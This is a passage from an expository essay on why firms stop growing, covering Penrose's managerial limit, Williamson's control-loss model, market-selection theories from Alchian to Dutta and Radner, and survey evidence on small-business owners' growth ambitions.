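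Tan and Mahoney did find that faster early growth was followed by slower later growth where the firm had sent few of its own people from Japan, or where the American market was unpredictable. This fits Penrose's account, since staff from headquarters can train local recruits, and everyone takes longer to learn an unpredictable market. But the slowdown was small. They estimated that even a firm that sent nobody from Japan would lose only about 3 percentage points of later growth for every 100 points of early growth, while later growth averaged 47 percent. The sample was also small, since missing data had removed almost two thirds of the original 324 investments.

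The Swedish tests are much larger. Lockett and colleagues began with all 11,748 private firms in Sweden that had at least 20 employees in 1996, and studied the 6,433 that had existed since 1987 and grown over the period. They separated *organic growth*, in which a firm hires people itself, from growth through buying other firms. Organic growth in each of the three previous years slowed organic growth in the current year, but the result was statistically significant only for years in which the firm was growing. Across all years, the estimates were about as large but too noisy to distinguish from zero. The researchers separated out the growing years because Penrose focused on growing firms, but sorting years by their outcome can distort the relationship they wanted to measure.

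In *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011) ran a later version of the analysis on 11,525 Swedish firms. They found that if a firm's organic growth was 10 percentage points faster in one year, it was about 1 point slower the next. In *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026) repeated this analysis with 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 and found a slowdown of 4.4 points.

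The Dutch result doesn't mean that the Penrose effect has become four times as strong, because the method can itself create an apparent slowdown. It compares each year's growth with the same firm's average. If one year is above that average, the firm's other years must average below it, even if growth is pure luck. The apparent slowdown is larger when there are fewer years. In the simplest version of the method, luck alone would produce a slowdown of about 2.4 points with four observations per firm, as in the Dutch data, and about 1.1 points with nine, as in the Swedish data. These are only rough benchmarks, since the actual analyses also control for firm size and other factors. Still, luck could account for most of the Swedish result of 2011 and a good part of the Dutch one. The 2007 study used a method designed to avoid this problem, and its evidence was weaker.

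Ordinary fluctuations in work have a similar effect. A building firm that hires ten people for one large contract and lets them go when it ends will grow fast and then shrink, whether or not anyone had time to train them.

Researchers who accept that the slowdown is real disagree about its cause. Lockett and colleagues argue that the need to train managers can't explain all of it, because growing firms also use up the easiest opportunities near their existing business and then have to look further afield. Training managers faster wouldn't solve this second problem.

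Franchising provides a more direct test, because a company that franchises its brand lets other people run the outlets and so needs fewer managers of its own. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies from the 1990s in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own branches. But franchisees usually invest their own money too, so franchising may also have eased a shortage of capital.

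A firm can also buy another firm along with its managers. In Sweden, such purchases were immediately followed by faster organic growth. In the Netherlands, they slowed organic growth slightly in the first year, then raised it between the second and fourth years. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that managers must first spend time combining the two businesses, as Penrose would have expected. Ten percentage points of growth by acquisition eventually added only about 0.2 points to organic growth.

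The Dutch data also include more than 16,000 firms that averaged at least 20 percent growth a year for three years, in staff or sales. These firms slowed after a fast year about as much as other firms did, yet they continued to expand. The Penrose effect is probably real for firms whose new managers take a long time to train, but it seems to slow growth rather than prevent it.

### Orders that get lost on the way down

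Penrose's limit eases as new managers learn the business, but the economist Oliver Williamson described a limit that gets worse as a firm grows. His 1967 article *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* compares a company to a line of people passing on a rumor. He used an experiment as an illustration, retold in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). Eighteen people drew an owl one after another, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

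Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If 90 percent of an order survives each of six steps down the hierarchy, 53 percent (0.9⁶) reaches the bottom. Reports also get distorted on the way up, so the people at the top base their orders on inaccurate information. This can happen even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing, and conflicting aims make it worse.

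A firm could have fewer layers by putting more people under each boss. With ten people per boss, a hundred workers need two layers of bosses, and with five per boss they need three. But a boss with ten subordinates has less time for each of them, so more may go wrong at each step.

A simple version of the model shows how lost control can cap the size of a firm. Each boss supervises five people, and everyone earns $40,000 a year. A worker who did exactly what the head of the firm wanted would produce goods worth $100,000, and the price doesn't fall as output rises. At each level of the hierarchy, 90 percent of the intention survives.

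| Layers of bosses | Workers | Intention that arrives | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 66% | $9.8 million |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | $28.3 million |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | $49.1 million |
| 7 | 78,125 | 48% | −$169.5 million |

Profit peaks at six layers, and adding a seventh turns it into a large loss. But the peak is extremely sensitive to how much of the leader's intentions survives each step. The most profitable firm has three layers and 125 workers if 85 percent survives, but 13 layers and more than a billion workers if 95 percent does, which is no limit in practice. Nobody can measure this loss precisely enough to choose between these cases, so the model explains how a cap could arise but can't be used to locate it. In the model, slightly better communication could also allow much larger firms.

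This argument depends on whether people lower in the hierarchy can correct the errors. Williamson assumed that errors accumulate. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that good monitoring could prevent this, so that firms could grow without limit and stay efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their argument because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true if the copy is all a worker has, but a worker who has read the chief executive's memo, or who knows the job well, can notice that the boss has misunderstood something. Some orders are also harder to garble than others. A sales target can pass through six layers unchanged, while advice on how to treat customers probably can't.

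Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if it never grows. They simulated a boss and a worker who exchange slightly garbled messages over 100 rounds of decisions. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of the ten runs they show, and eventually collapsed in the other two when those ran longer. But an earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse until they added the assumption, based on psychological experiments, that poor information becomes disproportionately more distorted. They acknowledge that the model doesn't prove anything, and it seems to depend too heavily on that assumption to support such a sweeping claim.

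Evidence from real firms gives Williamson some support. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, analyzed 784 large American manufacturers and found that the disadvantages of scale reduced growth and profitability, while the advantages of scale increased them. He compared different firms at one time, so his data can't show what happened to any one firm as it grew.

Williamson's theory explains why giant firms aren't even larger. It explains little about American firms with fewer than 20 employees, most of which need only one or two layers of bosses. If their owners choose not to grow, it is unlikely to be because instructions get lost between layers.

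### What happens when a limit goes

The four theories predict different behavior from a firm once its obstacle disappears. The figures in this table come from the examples above.

| Theory | What holds the firm back | What happens without it | What stops growth next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumol | The profit that shareholders insist on | Output rises from about 47 to 50 | Selling more would reduce revenue |
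| Marris | The threat of takeover | Growth rises from 10 to about 12.4 percent a year | The firm already reinvests all its profit |
| Penrose | The time it takes to train managers | The firm grows as fast as it can find customers and money | Demand or finance |
| Williamson | Orders that go astray between layers | Every extra layer adds to profit | Demand |

Freeing managers from their shareholders changes surprisingly little in the first two examples, because the organizations soon reach another limit. Removing Penrose's or Williamson's obstacle has a much larger effect. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues think AI may ease the shortage of managers' time, though whether AI systems themselves escape these limits is a separate question.

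The cheap-growth test separates the two larger obstacles. A firm that lacks only trained managers will expand as soon as growth becomes cheap, since the need to train them only made growing harder. A firm at Williamson's peak will stay where it is, because more orders would still get lost inside a larger firm. In Marris's model, cheap growth would also end much of the disagreement between managers and owners. If fast growth no longer lowered the rate of profit, shareholders would want it too, and nobody in the firm would have a reason to limit it.

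A firm can meet these limits one after another. A firm that starts with five workers and grows by 20 percent a year takes about 44 years to reach the 15,625 workers at which profit peaks in Williamson's example. If new managers needed no training, it could reach that size as quickly as it found customers, but it would still have a reason to stop there.

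## The view that competition removes organizations that do not expand

Williamson's and Penrose's limits come from inside the firm, but competition with rivals can also determine how large a firm has to be. The *market selection hypothesis* holds that competition leaves only firms that act as if they maximized profit. If it is true, an abbey that limits its brewing, or a firm whose owner stops at seven employees, may exist only because competition hasn't removed it yet.

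But the hypothesis is about profit, and a firm that maximizes profit stops growing at its most profitable size. To conclude that organizations must expand or disappear, we also have to assume that profitable firms spend their profits on growth and that a firm eventually closes if its rivals outgrow it. Each assumption holds only under certain conditions.

### Surviving without maximizing

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight, although they were merely lucky. Alchian thought competition could work the same way. Firms that happen to do something profitable carry on, and the others run out of money.

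A firm can survive competition with any positive profit, even if it could earn more. Its profit depends on its rivals. Alchian compared business to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A firm that chooses not to expand can therefore survive among others that hold back, or among ambitious but poorly run ones. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a similar rule in an artificial market of AI agents, where agents that keep bidding more than they earn go insolvent.

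In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that a firm that behaves like a well-informed profit maximizer "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", even if habit or chance drives its decisions. Other firms, he thought, lose resources and need outside help to stay open. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximized profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an overview of evolutionary theories of business, notes that Alchian expected only relatively good firms to survive, while Friedman expected the best.

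The difference matters to the owner with seven employees, who earned 455 when she could have earned 500 with ten. By Alchian's standard she is safe. But suppose that new competitors push prices down until profit falls by 500 at every size. A firm with ten employees then breaks even, and hers loses 45 a year. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that only firms that had come close to the best possible result would survive active competition in the long run (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

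Even then, the owner might stay in business. She valued not managing three more people at 90, so she could cover the loss of 45 by paying herself less and still prefer the smaller firm. This is how Hurst and Pugsley's small owners survive alongside corporations. A company whose shareholders want only money has no such benefit to offset a loss.

Selection for profit can also favor a small firm directly. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry in which firms enter one at a time, produce a random amount that they never change, and leave when their wealth turns negative. Each firm sells a slightly different product, so it has to cut its price to sell more. In the long run, the survivors are the firms that happen to have the best technology, the most favorable market and the most profitable output, which is less than the amount that would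 minimize their average cost.

For example, a hypothetical brewery has its lowest average cost, $30 a crate, when it makes 40 crates a day. At 20 crates a day, the average cost is $35. Its regular customers will buy 20 crates a day at $35 each, but it can sell 40 only by cutting the price to $20. The brewery therefore breaks even at 20 crates and loses $400 a day at 40, even though each crate costs less to make.

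Sidney Winter was the first to test Friedman's argument with formal models, in his 1964 dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that the conclusion depended on several key assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned, including one about what firms do with their money.

### Why reinvested profit matters

Friedman's prosperous firm acquires the resources to expand, but its owners could use those resources for something else, as the monks of Westvleteren do. Winter and Richard Nelson closed this gap by assuming that firms finance their growth from their own earnings. Their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) stresses that the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out. Blume and Easley explain that profit maximizers come to dominate the market in Nelson and Winter's model because their retained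 earnings grow fastest. The model keeps prices fixed and gives every firm access to the same technology.

Reinvestment can matter more to a firm's growth than profitability. Suppose two firms start with the same capital. One earns 10 percent a year on it and pays half of that to its owners, while the other earns 8 percent and reinvests everything. The first grows by 5 percent a year and the second by 8 percent, so after 50 years the less profitable firm is about four times as large. If competition rewards growth in capital, it therefore favors firms whose owners reinvest, and even a highly profitable firm will fall behind if its owners spend the profits.

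In 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley obtained a precise version of this result for investors. Each trader in their model has one rule for how much wealth to save and another for how to divide the savings among assets. Each asset pays out in only one possible state of the world. If one trader has the highest saving rate and divides the savings according to the states' true probabilities, that trader ends up with all the wealth.

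For example, suppose each year has a 60 percent chance of being wet and a 40 percent chance of being dry. Traders buy claims that pay out in either wet years or dry years, and the owners of the winning claims share the whole pot in proportion to what they staked. Anna knows the odds, saves 95 percent of her wealth each year, and divides her savings 60 to 40 between wet-year and dry-year claims. Ben thinks the odds are even and divides his savings equally, but he saves 98 percent of his wealth.

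In a wet year, Anna has 57 percent of her wealth on the winning claim and Ben has 49 percent, so her wealth rises by about 16 percent relative to his. In a dry year, she has only 38 percent on the winning claim and Ben again has 49 percent, so her wealth falls by about 22 percent relative to his. Over ten years with six wet ones, she loses about 10 percent relative to Ben. If they start equally rich, she has only about a quarter of their combined wealth after ten such decades. If they had saved at the same rate, her better judgment would have made her the richer of the two.

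Anna isn't making a mistake, because she enjoys the 5 percent she spends each year. A restrained organization may likewise get what it wants from money it gives away. In the model, success is measured only by share of wealth, so this spending counts as a loss even when the owner values what it buys.

Other assumptions change which traders survive. Blume and Easley's survey describes economies in which people are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event. In these economies, the traders who survive are those with correct beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk. When people can't make all those trades, the result can reverse. Overoptimistic traders may drive asset prices so high that sensible traders choose to consume more and save less. That choice is right for them, but their wealth shrinks until the optimists own almost everything.

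Speed of learning also matters. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares traders who learn the odds in different ways and reinvest their wealth. Slower learners can do well for a while, but faster ones eventually drive them out. In all these models, small advantages compound through reinvestment, so an organization that doesn't reinvest can't build on its advantages.

### How changing prices can remove the wrong firms

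Nelson and Winter hold prices fixed, which leaves out an important effect of growth. When a successful firm expands, it makes more of its product, the price falls, and the firm may stop being successful. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond in this way. If such an economy settles down, only profit maximizers remain and the outcome is efficient, but the economy may never settle down.

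In their most striking example, four firms use the same input to make two goods that customers want together. The goods could be cups and saucers, and the input clay. The firms get different amounts from one unit of clay:

| | Cups | Saucers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 are the efficient ones. If they split a unit of clay 30 to 70, they make 0.335 cups and 0.73 saucers, which is more of both than firm 4 makes from the same clay. Another split outproduces firm 3 in the same way.

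If firm 1 has a lot of capital one year, it makes so many cups that their price collapses. It loses money and buys less clay, so cups are scarce the next year and their price soars. The profits from that year then pay for another glut. When customers have little use for a cup without a saucer, these price swings never die out.

Such swings hurt specialists most. Suppose that clay costs $1 a unit and that firms reinvest everything they earn. In one year cups sell for $2 and saucers for 20 cents, and in the next year the prices are reversed. Firm 1 turns each dollar into $2.02 in the first year but only 40 cents in the second. Its average return is 21 percent a year, but a dollar invested over both years shrinks to 81 cents. Firm 4 turns each dollar into 74 cents in the first year and $1.46 in the second. Its average return is only 10 percent a year, but a dollar invested over both years grows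 to $1.08. If both goods always sold for $1, firm 1 would earn 10 percent a year and firm 4 would earn nothing.

Blume and Easley found that only the two inefficient firms survive when customers insist strongly enough on having both goods. Firm 1, which has superior technology, fails. An entrepreneur who then enters with the same technology also fails, even when starting with a third of the industry's capital.

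The example undermines Friedman's claim that the best firms win, but it gives little support to the idea that small firms can survive. Firms 1 and 2 are efficient specialists that fail separately. If they merged into a larger and more varied firm, they could divide the clay sensibly and drive out firms 3 and 4. The example also assumes that customers rarely substitute one good for the other, so it shows that selection can go wrong, but not that it often does.

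Capital markets do not always solve the problem. Investors who foresaw a glut of cups would not put money into firm 1 just before it, and in the same model, investors with correct expectations never fund an inefficient firm. But investors with mistaken expectations can keep such firms going, and may even grow richer.

### Why a profit maximizer eventually goes bankrupt

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Dutta and Radner reached the opposite conclusion from Friedman's. In their model, firms that maximize profit are certain to fail, and many firms with other aims can last forever.

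They define profit as the payments that owners can expect to take out of the firm, with later payments counting for less because owners could have earned interest in the meantime. The firm's earnings go up and down at random, and it fails if its capital runs out. The argument has four steps:

1. An extra dollar kept in the firm protects it against losses and may help it earn more. The more capital the firm already has, the less the extra dollar adds.
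2. At some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call b*, a dollar inside the firm is worth exactly a dollar in the owners' hands. A profit maximizer pays out everything above that level.
3. The firm's capital therefore never rises above b*, and a long enough run of losses can always use it up.
4. Such a run may be very unlikely in any one year, but over unlimited time it is certain to come.

Suppose a firm earns $10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The best ceiling, b*, is about $84 million. If the firm starts at this ceiling, it lasts about 120 years on average. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the owners want to take money out sooner, so the ceiling drops to $57 million and the average life to about 27 years.

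Now suppose that the firm pays its owners a fixed amount each year, below its average earnings, and keeps the rest. Its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payment to owners, y is starting capital and s is the variance of yearly earnings, here 20² or 400. The table gives the results for the same firm with starting capital of $84 million and interest at 5 percent.

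| Payments to owners | Chance of never failing | Value of the payments today |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million | 0% | $200 million |
| $9 million a year | 34% | $142 million |
| $8 million a year | 57% | $134 million |
| $5 million a year | 88% | $94 million |

Dutta and Radner argue that cautious firms can still attract investors, even though owners give up a lot of money for safety here, because a very productive firm can give investors less than its best and still match what they would get elsewhere. If other investments offer $1.10 of present value for each dollar, investors who put up $84 million want payments worth about $92 million. Even the most cautious firm in the table meets that standard. In another of their examples, the founder takes no pay at first and leaves the money in the firm as a reserve, so investors earn no less than the market rate.

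An important exception is the case where anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then never need to accept less than the maximum return, so only profit maximizers would get funding. If copying takes any time at all, some firms that don't maximize profit can get funding too.

Dutta and Radner also allow new firms to enter every year. The number of profit maximizers levels off because old ones fail as new ones start, while the number of firms that never fail keeps rising until they make up almost all firms. This can take a very long time. Suppose that 100 profit maximizers and 10 firms that will never fail start each year. If the profit maximizers last 120 years on average, there will be about 12,000 of them at any time, and the others will need 1,200 years to catch up. Markets and technologies change much sooner than that.

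The model favors firms that hold reserves, but not all small firms do. A profit maximizer fails because it stops adding to its capital once it has what it considers enough. The survivors keep saving, and in the example they do so without enlarging their operations, since average earnings stay at $10 million. A firm of fixed size can therefore last forever if it builds up enough cash. A firm that stays small and gives away its surplus lacks this protection. The monks of Westvleteren, for example, had no reserves to draw on when the abbey needed rebuilding.

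The main model also leaves out rivals who take a firm's customers. Dutta and Radner report that their preliminary work on this kind of competition gave no general answer about whether profit maximizers would outlast other firms or fail.

### Growing in order to hurt a rival

When an industry has only a few firms, each firm's output affects the others' profits. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm can then improve its chances of outlasting its rivals through what biologists call spiteful behavior, in which it gives up some profit to harm them more than it harms itself.

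Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 110 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 20 to make. If each firm maximizes its own profit, given what the other does, both make 30 units. The price is 50, and each earns 900 before overheads.

Now one firm raises its output to 45. The price drops to 35 for both of them. The expanding firm earns 675, which is 225 less than before, but its rival's earnings fall by 450, to 450. If each firm has overheads of 550, the rival is losing money and will close once its savings run out. The survivor can then keep making 45 units, sell them at 65 each, and earn 2,025.

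The rival's most profitable response now is to make room for the aggressive firm by cutting its own output to 22.5. That would raise the rival's earnings to about 506, still too little to cover its overheads, and the aggressive firm's earnings to about 1,013, more than it made before it expanded.

Deliberate restraint has the opposite effect. If one of the original firms cuts its output from 30 to 20 because its owners prefer a quieter business, the price rises to 60. The restrained firm then earns 800, which is 100 less than before. Its rival earns 300 more, or 1,200, without changing its output, and can spend the extra money on growth.

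In a market with few firms, competition can favor firms that expand beyond their most profitable size. The effect fades as the number of firms rises. A small bakery among a thousand can't move the price of bread enough to hurt its competitors, so baking too much mostly reduces its own profit.

### When losing share is fatal

Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one stays there while the other grows by 5 percent a year. After 50 years, the growing firm is about 11.5 times its original size, and the static firm has 8 percent of their combined total. The static firm still has as many employees and customers as it did at the start, and if it was profitable then, its smaller share does not by itself make it unprofitable.

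The static firm's share changes each year in proportion to the gap between its growth and the two firms' average growth, weighted by size. The firm loses about 1.2 percentage points of share in the first year, but only about a third of a point in the 51st. Biologists use the same rule, called the *replicator equation*, to describe how types of organism become more or less common. Norman shows that consumers' shares of total spending also follow it under certain assumptions.

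Growth rates can change as shares change. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the equation to traders and finds that less rational traders can persist alongside more rational ones, depending on how the two groups affect each other's returns and on the difference in the frictions they face. A small brewery might also do better as small breweries become rare, if some drinkers dislike large ones.

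Selection can also be very slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competing organizations take a very long time to approach a steady state, and weaker strategies often survive because they gained a foothold early. Finding out how long real organizations last among growing rivals requires historical evidence. In theory, at least four things can cause a business with a falling market share to fail.

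One danger for a firm that does not expand is that the smallest size at which a firm can operate may rise. Suppose a static firm has sales of 100 and costs of 90, including 10 for developing new products. A rival starts at the same size, grows 5% a year and also spends a tenth of its sales on development. Customers expect both firms' products to be equally advanced. After 14 years the rival has doubled in size and spends about 20 on development. Matching that would take the static firm's whole profit. After 50 years it would need to spend about 115, which is more than its total sales. This is a serious danger in an industry like car-making, but a plumber doesn't have to match the research budget of a larger plumbing company.

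Falling prices can have the same effect. If the growing firm cuts its costs and lowers its price by 1 percent a year, and the static firm has to match it, the static firm's sales fall below its costs of 90 in the eleventh year. But a firm can cut its costs without getting bigger, as the monks of Westvleteren did when they doubled up their brews. A firm that limits only its size is therefore safer than one that also stops improving, because the latter has no defense against falling prices.

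A larger rival can also buy the static firm. At the start, the two firms are worth about the same, so the purchase would cost the rival about its own value. After 50 years, it would cost less than a tenth of the rival's value, if both firms are worth the same per dollar of sales. Restraint may also make the firm more attractive to a buyer. A buyer of Westvleteren, for example, could raise its prices to what resellers already charge. But however large the rival is, the owners still have to agree to sell. Dutta and Radner add that a bidder may have to pay for a large block of shares and a fight with the managers, and may lose the managers' knowledge of the firm.

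The static firm is in the most direct danger when both firms need a resource whose supply is fixed. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, the economy has the same amount of input every year, and each firm gets a share in proportion to its spending. In the table below, the static firm's spending stays constant while its rival's rises by 5 percent a year.

| Years | Static firm's share | Its output if both can expand freely | Its output if they share a fixed input |
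|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 34% | 100 | 67 |
| 50 | 8% | 100 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 100 | 1.5 |

If the supply of an input is fixed, the static firm would have to increase its spending by 5 percent a year to stay the same size. An organization that doesn't want to grow would have to act like one that does to keep what it has. Shop sites in a city center and rights to fish in a lake are in nearly fixed supply. Ownership offers some protection, because a firm that owns its site doesn't have to bid for it every year, as long as the law protects its property and its owners refuse to sell.

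A firm is also safe in Blume and Easley's model if it is the only producer of something people want. As its output shrinks, the price of its product rises without limit, and so does its return on money it reinvests. Westvleteren may have a weaker form of this protection. St Bernardus struggled to grow after losing the abbey's licence, so drinkers may have cared about the monks' name as well as the recipe.

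## Is small size chosen or imposed?

A plumber with two employees may have decided against a third, or she may have advertised for months without finding one. Hurst and Pugsley tried to tell these cases apart by looking at what people wanted before their firms had much chance to grow.

### What new business owners want

In the fall of 2005, researchers for the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics screened 31,845 Americans and identified 1,214 who were starting a business. All had taken some step toward it in the past year and expected to own at least part of it. None had a business in operation yet, so any preference for staying small could hardly be an excuse for having failed to grow.

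Interviewers asked respondents to choose between two descriptions of their future firm. Only 24 percent wanted it to be "as large as possible". Most of the others preferred a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. The median respondent expected to have four employees after five years. A quarter expected at least ten, and a tenth at least 29.

The two descriptions left out everything in between, so someone who hoped to employ 30 people and then stop had no good answer. The 24 percent is therefore a rough count of people with no limit in mind. Many of the others did want some growth, such as going from no employees to four and then stopping.

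The respondents could also give up to two reasons, in their own words, for starting a business. About half gave a nonpecuniary reason, 41 percent cited a business idea or a new product, and 34 percent cited income. Fewer than 4 percent cited a lack of other work. Respondents mentioned enjoying the work more often than being their own boss. Hurst and Pugsley counted "job security/financial independence" as nonpecuniary, which is debatable.

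They argue that people who want independence also want small firms, but their own estimates suggest the link is weak. About 24 percent of people who gave a nonpecuniary reason and had no new idea wanted the firm to be as large as possible. The figure was about 29 percent among people who gave neither kind of reason, most of whom wanted income, and about 32 percent among people with a new idea and no nonpecuniary reason. The 8-point gap between the first and last groups was statistically significant in the full sample, but a similar gap among the 602 people who already had some revenue was not. A large majority of every group wanted to stay small, including people who went into business for the money, so love of independence can't be the whole explanation.

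People may also misreport their motives. When economists discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution, Edward Lazear said that he routinely asks his business students whether they want the degree for the money, and only a handful say yes. He would have asked new owners how much income they would give up to be their own boss. Jesse Rothstein added that hairdressers, for example, have little choice but to run a small business, whatever they tell an interviewer. In a more recent government survey, money ranked higher, at the top of the list with being one's own boss (U.S. Census Bureau, *Money and Being Your Own Boss Are Top Motivators for Owning a Business*, 2025).

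### How much small firms grow

Few small firms grow much, whether or not their owners want them to. In a 2003 Federal Reserve survey that Hurst and Pugsley analyzed, 21 percent of firms with fewer than 20 employees had more staff than three years earlier, 66 percent had the same number, and 13 percent had fewer. The sample leaves out any firm that had grown past 19 employees, so the figures somewhat understate growth.

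Another survey followed firms founded in 2004. Of the 2,617 that survived to 2008, 42 percent had added employees, but only 11 percent had added more than five and 3.6 percent more than ten.

Many new owners also ended up with even smaller firms than they had hoped for. Four years after the first interviews, 162 of the people starting businesses in 2006 were known to have revenue from the same venture. They had expected a median of three employees, but nearly all had one or none. Hardly anyone had grown, so actual size did not differ between people with different motives. A preference for a small firm may therefore have limited how far these owners would grow, but something else kept most of them below that limit. Some had probably been too optimistic. In comments sent to the Brookings meeting, Antoinette Schoar cited research showing that entrepreneurs who want to grow tend to overestimate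 their prospects.

The economist John Haltiwanger, in a comment published with the paper, objected to its focus on the typical firm. The median young firm that survives barely grows, but a few grow so fast that the mean growth rate is high. In the industries where small businesses are most common, start-ups and firms growing by more than 20 percent a year created over 80 percent of new jobs.

How common restraint appears depends on whether we survey owners or workers. If 96 out of 100 owners stay small and four expand without limit, those four may end up employing most of the people in the trade.

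### Newer surveys of owners' plans

More recent surveys give very different impressions of how many owners want to grow. The British government's *Longitudinal Small Business Survey 2024* (2025) draws on interviews at 8,396 firms with 1 to 249 employees. Ipsos' *SME Management Summary 2025* (2026) also covers British firms, including the many with no employees. In the United States, U.S. Bank surveyed 1,000 small business owners in 2026.

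| Survey | What owners wanted or expected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Longitudinal Small Business Survey 2024* | More employees in a year's time | 20% |
| Hurst and Pugsley | A firm "as large as possible" | 24% |
| Ipsos | Growth in the coming year | 41% |
| *Longitudinal Small Business Survey 2024* | Higher sales within three years | 71% |
| U.S. Bank | At least one move to grow in the next year | 91% |

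These figures differ partly because they define growth differently. A café owner who plans to advertise more and hopes to sell more coffee, but doesn't intend to hire anyone, would count as growing in some rows and not in others. Inflation raises a firm's sales revenue even if it sells the same amount every year, so a target for higher sales may involve no expansion. A bank that lends to growing businesses also has some reason to define growth broadly.

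The British government survey is the most useful because the same firms answered questions about both sales and staffing. Of these firms, 71 percent aimed to increase sales over the next three years, but 67 percent expected to employ the same number of people a year later and 13 percent expected to employ fewer. The different time spans explain part of the gap. Even so, many owners who want more business apparently don't want, or don't expect, a larger organization.

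Firms also plan growth more often than they achieve it. In the Ipsos survey, 41 percent of firms planned to grow, but *SME Finance Monitor Q4 2025 Report Chapter Summaries* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of established firms had recently grown, and that 18 percent had both grown and planned to grow again. Sustained growth is rarer still, as *The State of Small Business Britain* (Enterprise Research Centre, 2026) reports that just under 15 percent of small and medium-sized firms sustained sales growth over a period beginning in 2021.

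### What keeps owners from growing

In April 2024, the Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB), a lobby group for small firms, asked owners why their firm is its present size, which is more direct than asking about their plans. CFIB's *Why Firms Grow—or Don't* (2026) sorts 634 written answers by the reasons given, and many gave several. Owners mentioned costs in 44 percent of answers, shortages of labour or skills in 42 percent, weak demand or competition in 25 percent, financing in 15 percent and regulation in 6 percent. About 24 percent of answers described the firm's size as a good fit.

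CFIB thinks the true share of firms that fit their size is higher, because owners feel they ought to want growth. But its category also includes owners limited by circumstances, such as a fisherman with a nine-week season and a wholesaler whose suppliers assign it a sales territory, who may not want to be small. The share who chose their size is therefore probably below 24 percent of those who answered, unless many owners hid their real reasons.

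A few of the answers do look like bounded ambition. The owner of an Ontario car repair business had decided to stop at ten employees to protect staff morale and personal relationships with customers. "We could grow and the demand is there", the owner wrote. A shopkeeper in Saskatchewan liked running a very small business with one employee. In the cheap-growth test, both would presumably stay small. The shopkeeper seems to like smallness itself. The repair shop is harder to classify, because its owner might expand if someone found a way to keep 20 employees as happy and as close to customers as ten.

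#### Small trades

Some owners may have nothing to gain from growth because the best size in their trade is small. Hurst and Pugsley found that over two thirds of American firms with fewer than 20 employees were in 40 of 294 industries, such as plumbing, dentistry, law and hairdressing. In skilled crafts, firms of this size employed 48 percent of workers, compared with 20 percent in the whole economy. A dentist's output depends mostly on the dentist's own labor, and a second dentist needs nearly as much equipment as the first.

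Haltiwanger replied that these industries also contain very large firms. He measured the size of the average worker's firm, which can be far larger than the average firm. Suppose an industry has 99 firms with five employees each and one with 505. The average firm has ten employees, but the average worker's firm has about 258. By this measure, the average American accountant worked in a firm with more than 15,000 people. Haltiwanger also calculated that a firm's detailed industry explains only 12 percent of the variation in whether it has fewer than 20 employees.

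The 12 percent is a little unfair to Hurst and Pugsley, because most firms are small in every broad sector, from 72 percent in manufacturing to 92 percent in finance and farming. That leaves little variation for industry to explain. The accountants are a stronger objection. Hurst and Pugsley suggest that large and small firms in one industry often do different work, as corporate law firms and neighborhood law offices do. This is plausible, but it means the best size for a lawyer's firm depends on the kind of practice she chose, and she may have chosen that kind because she wanted a small firm. It is then hard to distinguish the effect of natural scale from that of preference.

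Haltiwanger preferred a third explanation, that most firms stay small because they have ordinary luck with productivity, demand and costs, while a few have extraordinary luck and become large. This produces the same lopsided pattern of growth even if every owner only wants profit, so growth records alone can't show that owners prefer to keep their firms small.

#### Lack of money

In Canada, only 15 percent of owners complained about a shortage of finance, fewer than we would expect if it were the main obstacle. In Britain, 72 percent of small and medium-sized employers already used some outside finance, including credit cards and overdrafts, and the obstacle they mentioned most was tax. These answers suggest that cheaper loans would leave most small firms about the same size, though they don't prove that money is easy to get, because owners who expect a refusal may never apply.

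According to Chicago Booth's *Many Entrepreneurs Don't Need Subsidies*, which summarizes Hurst and Pugsley's later work, the two economists similarly accept that some small businesses would grow faster with more cash and fewer rules, but not those whose owners have other aims. Haltiwanger added that a credit shortage may hardly affect the typical small firm but seriously harm the few that would otherwise grow fast. Finance could therefore greatly affect the number of large firms while explaining little about the number of small ones.

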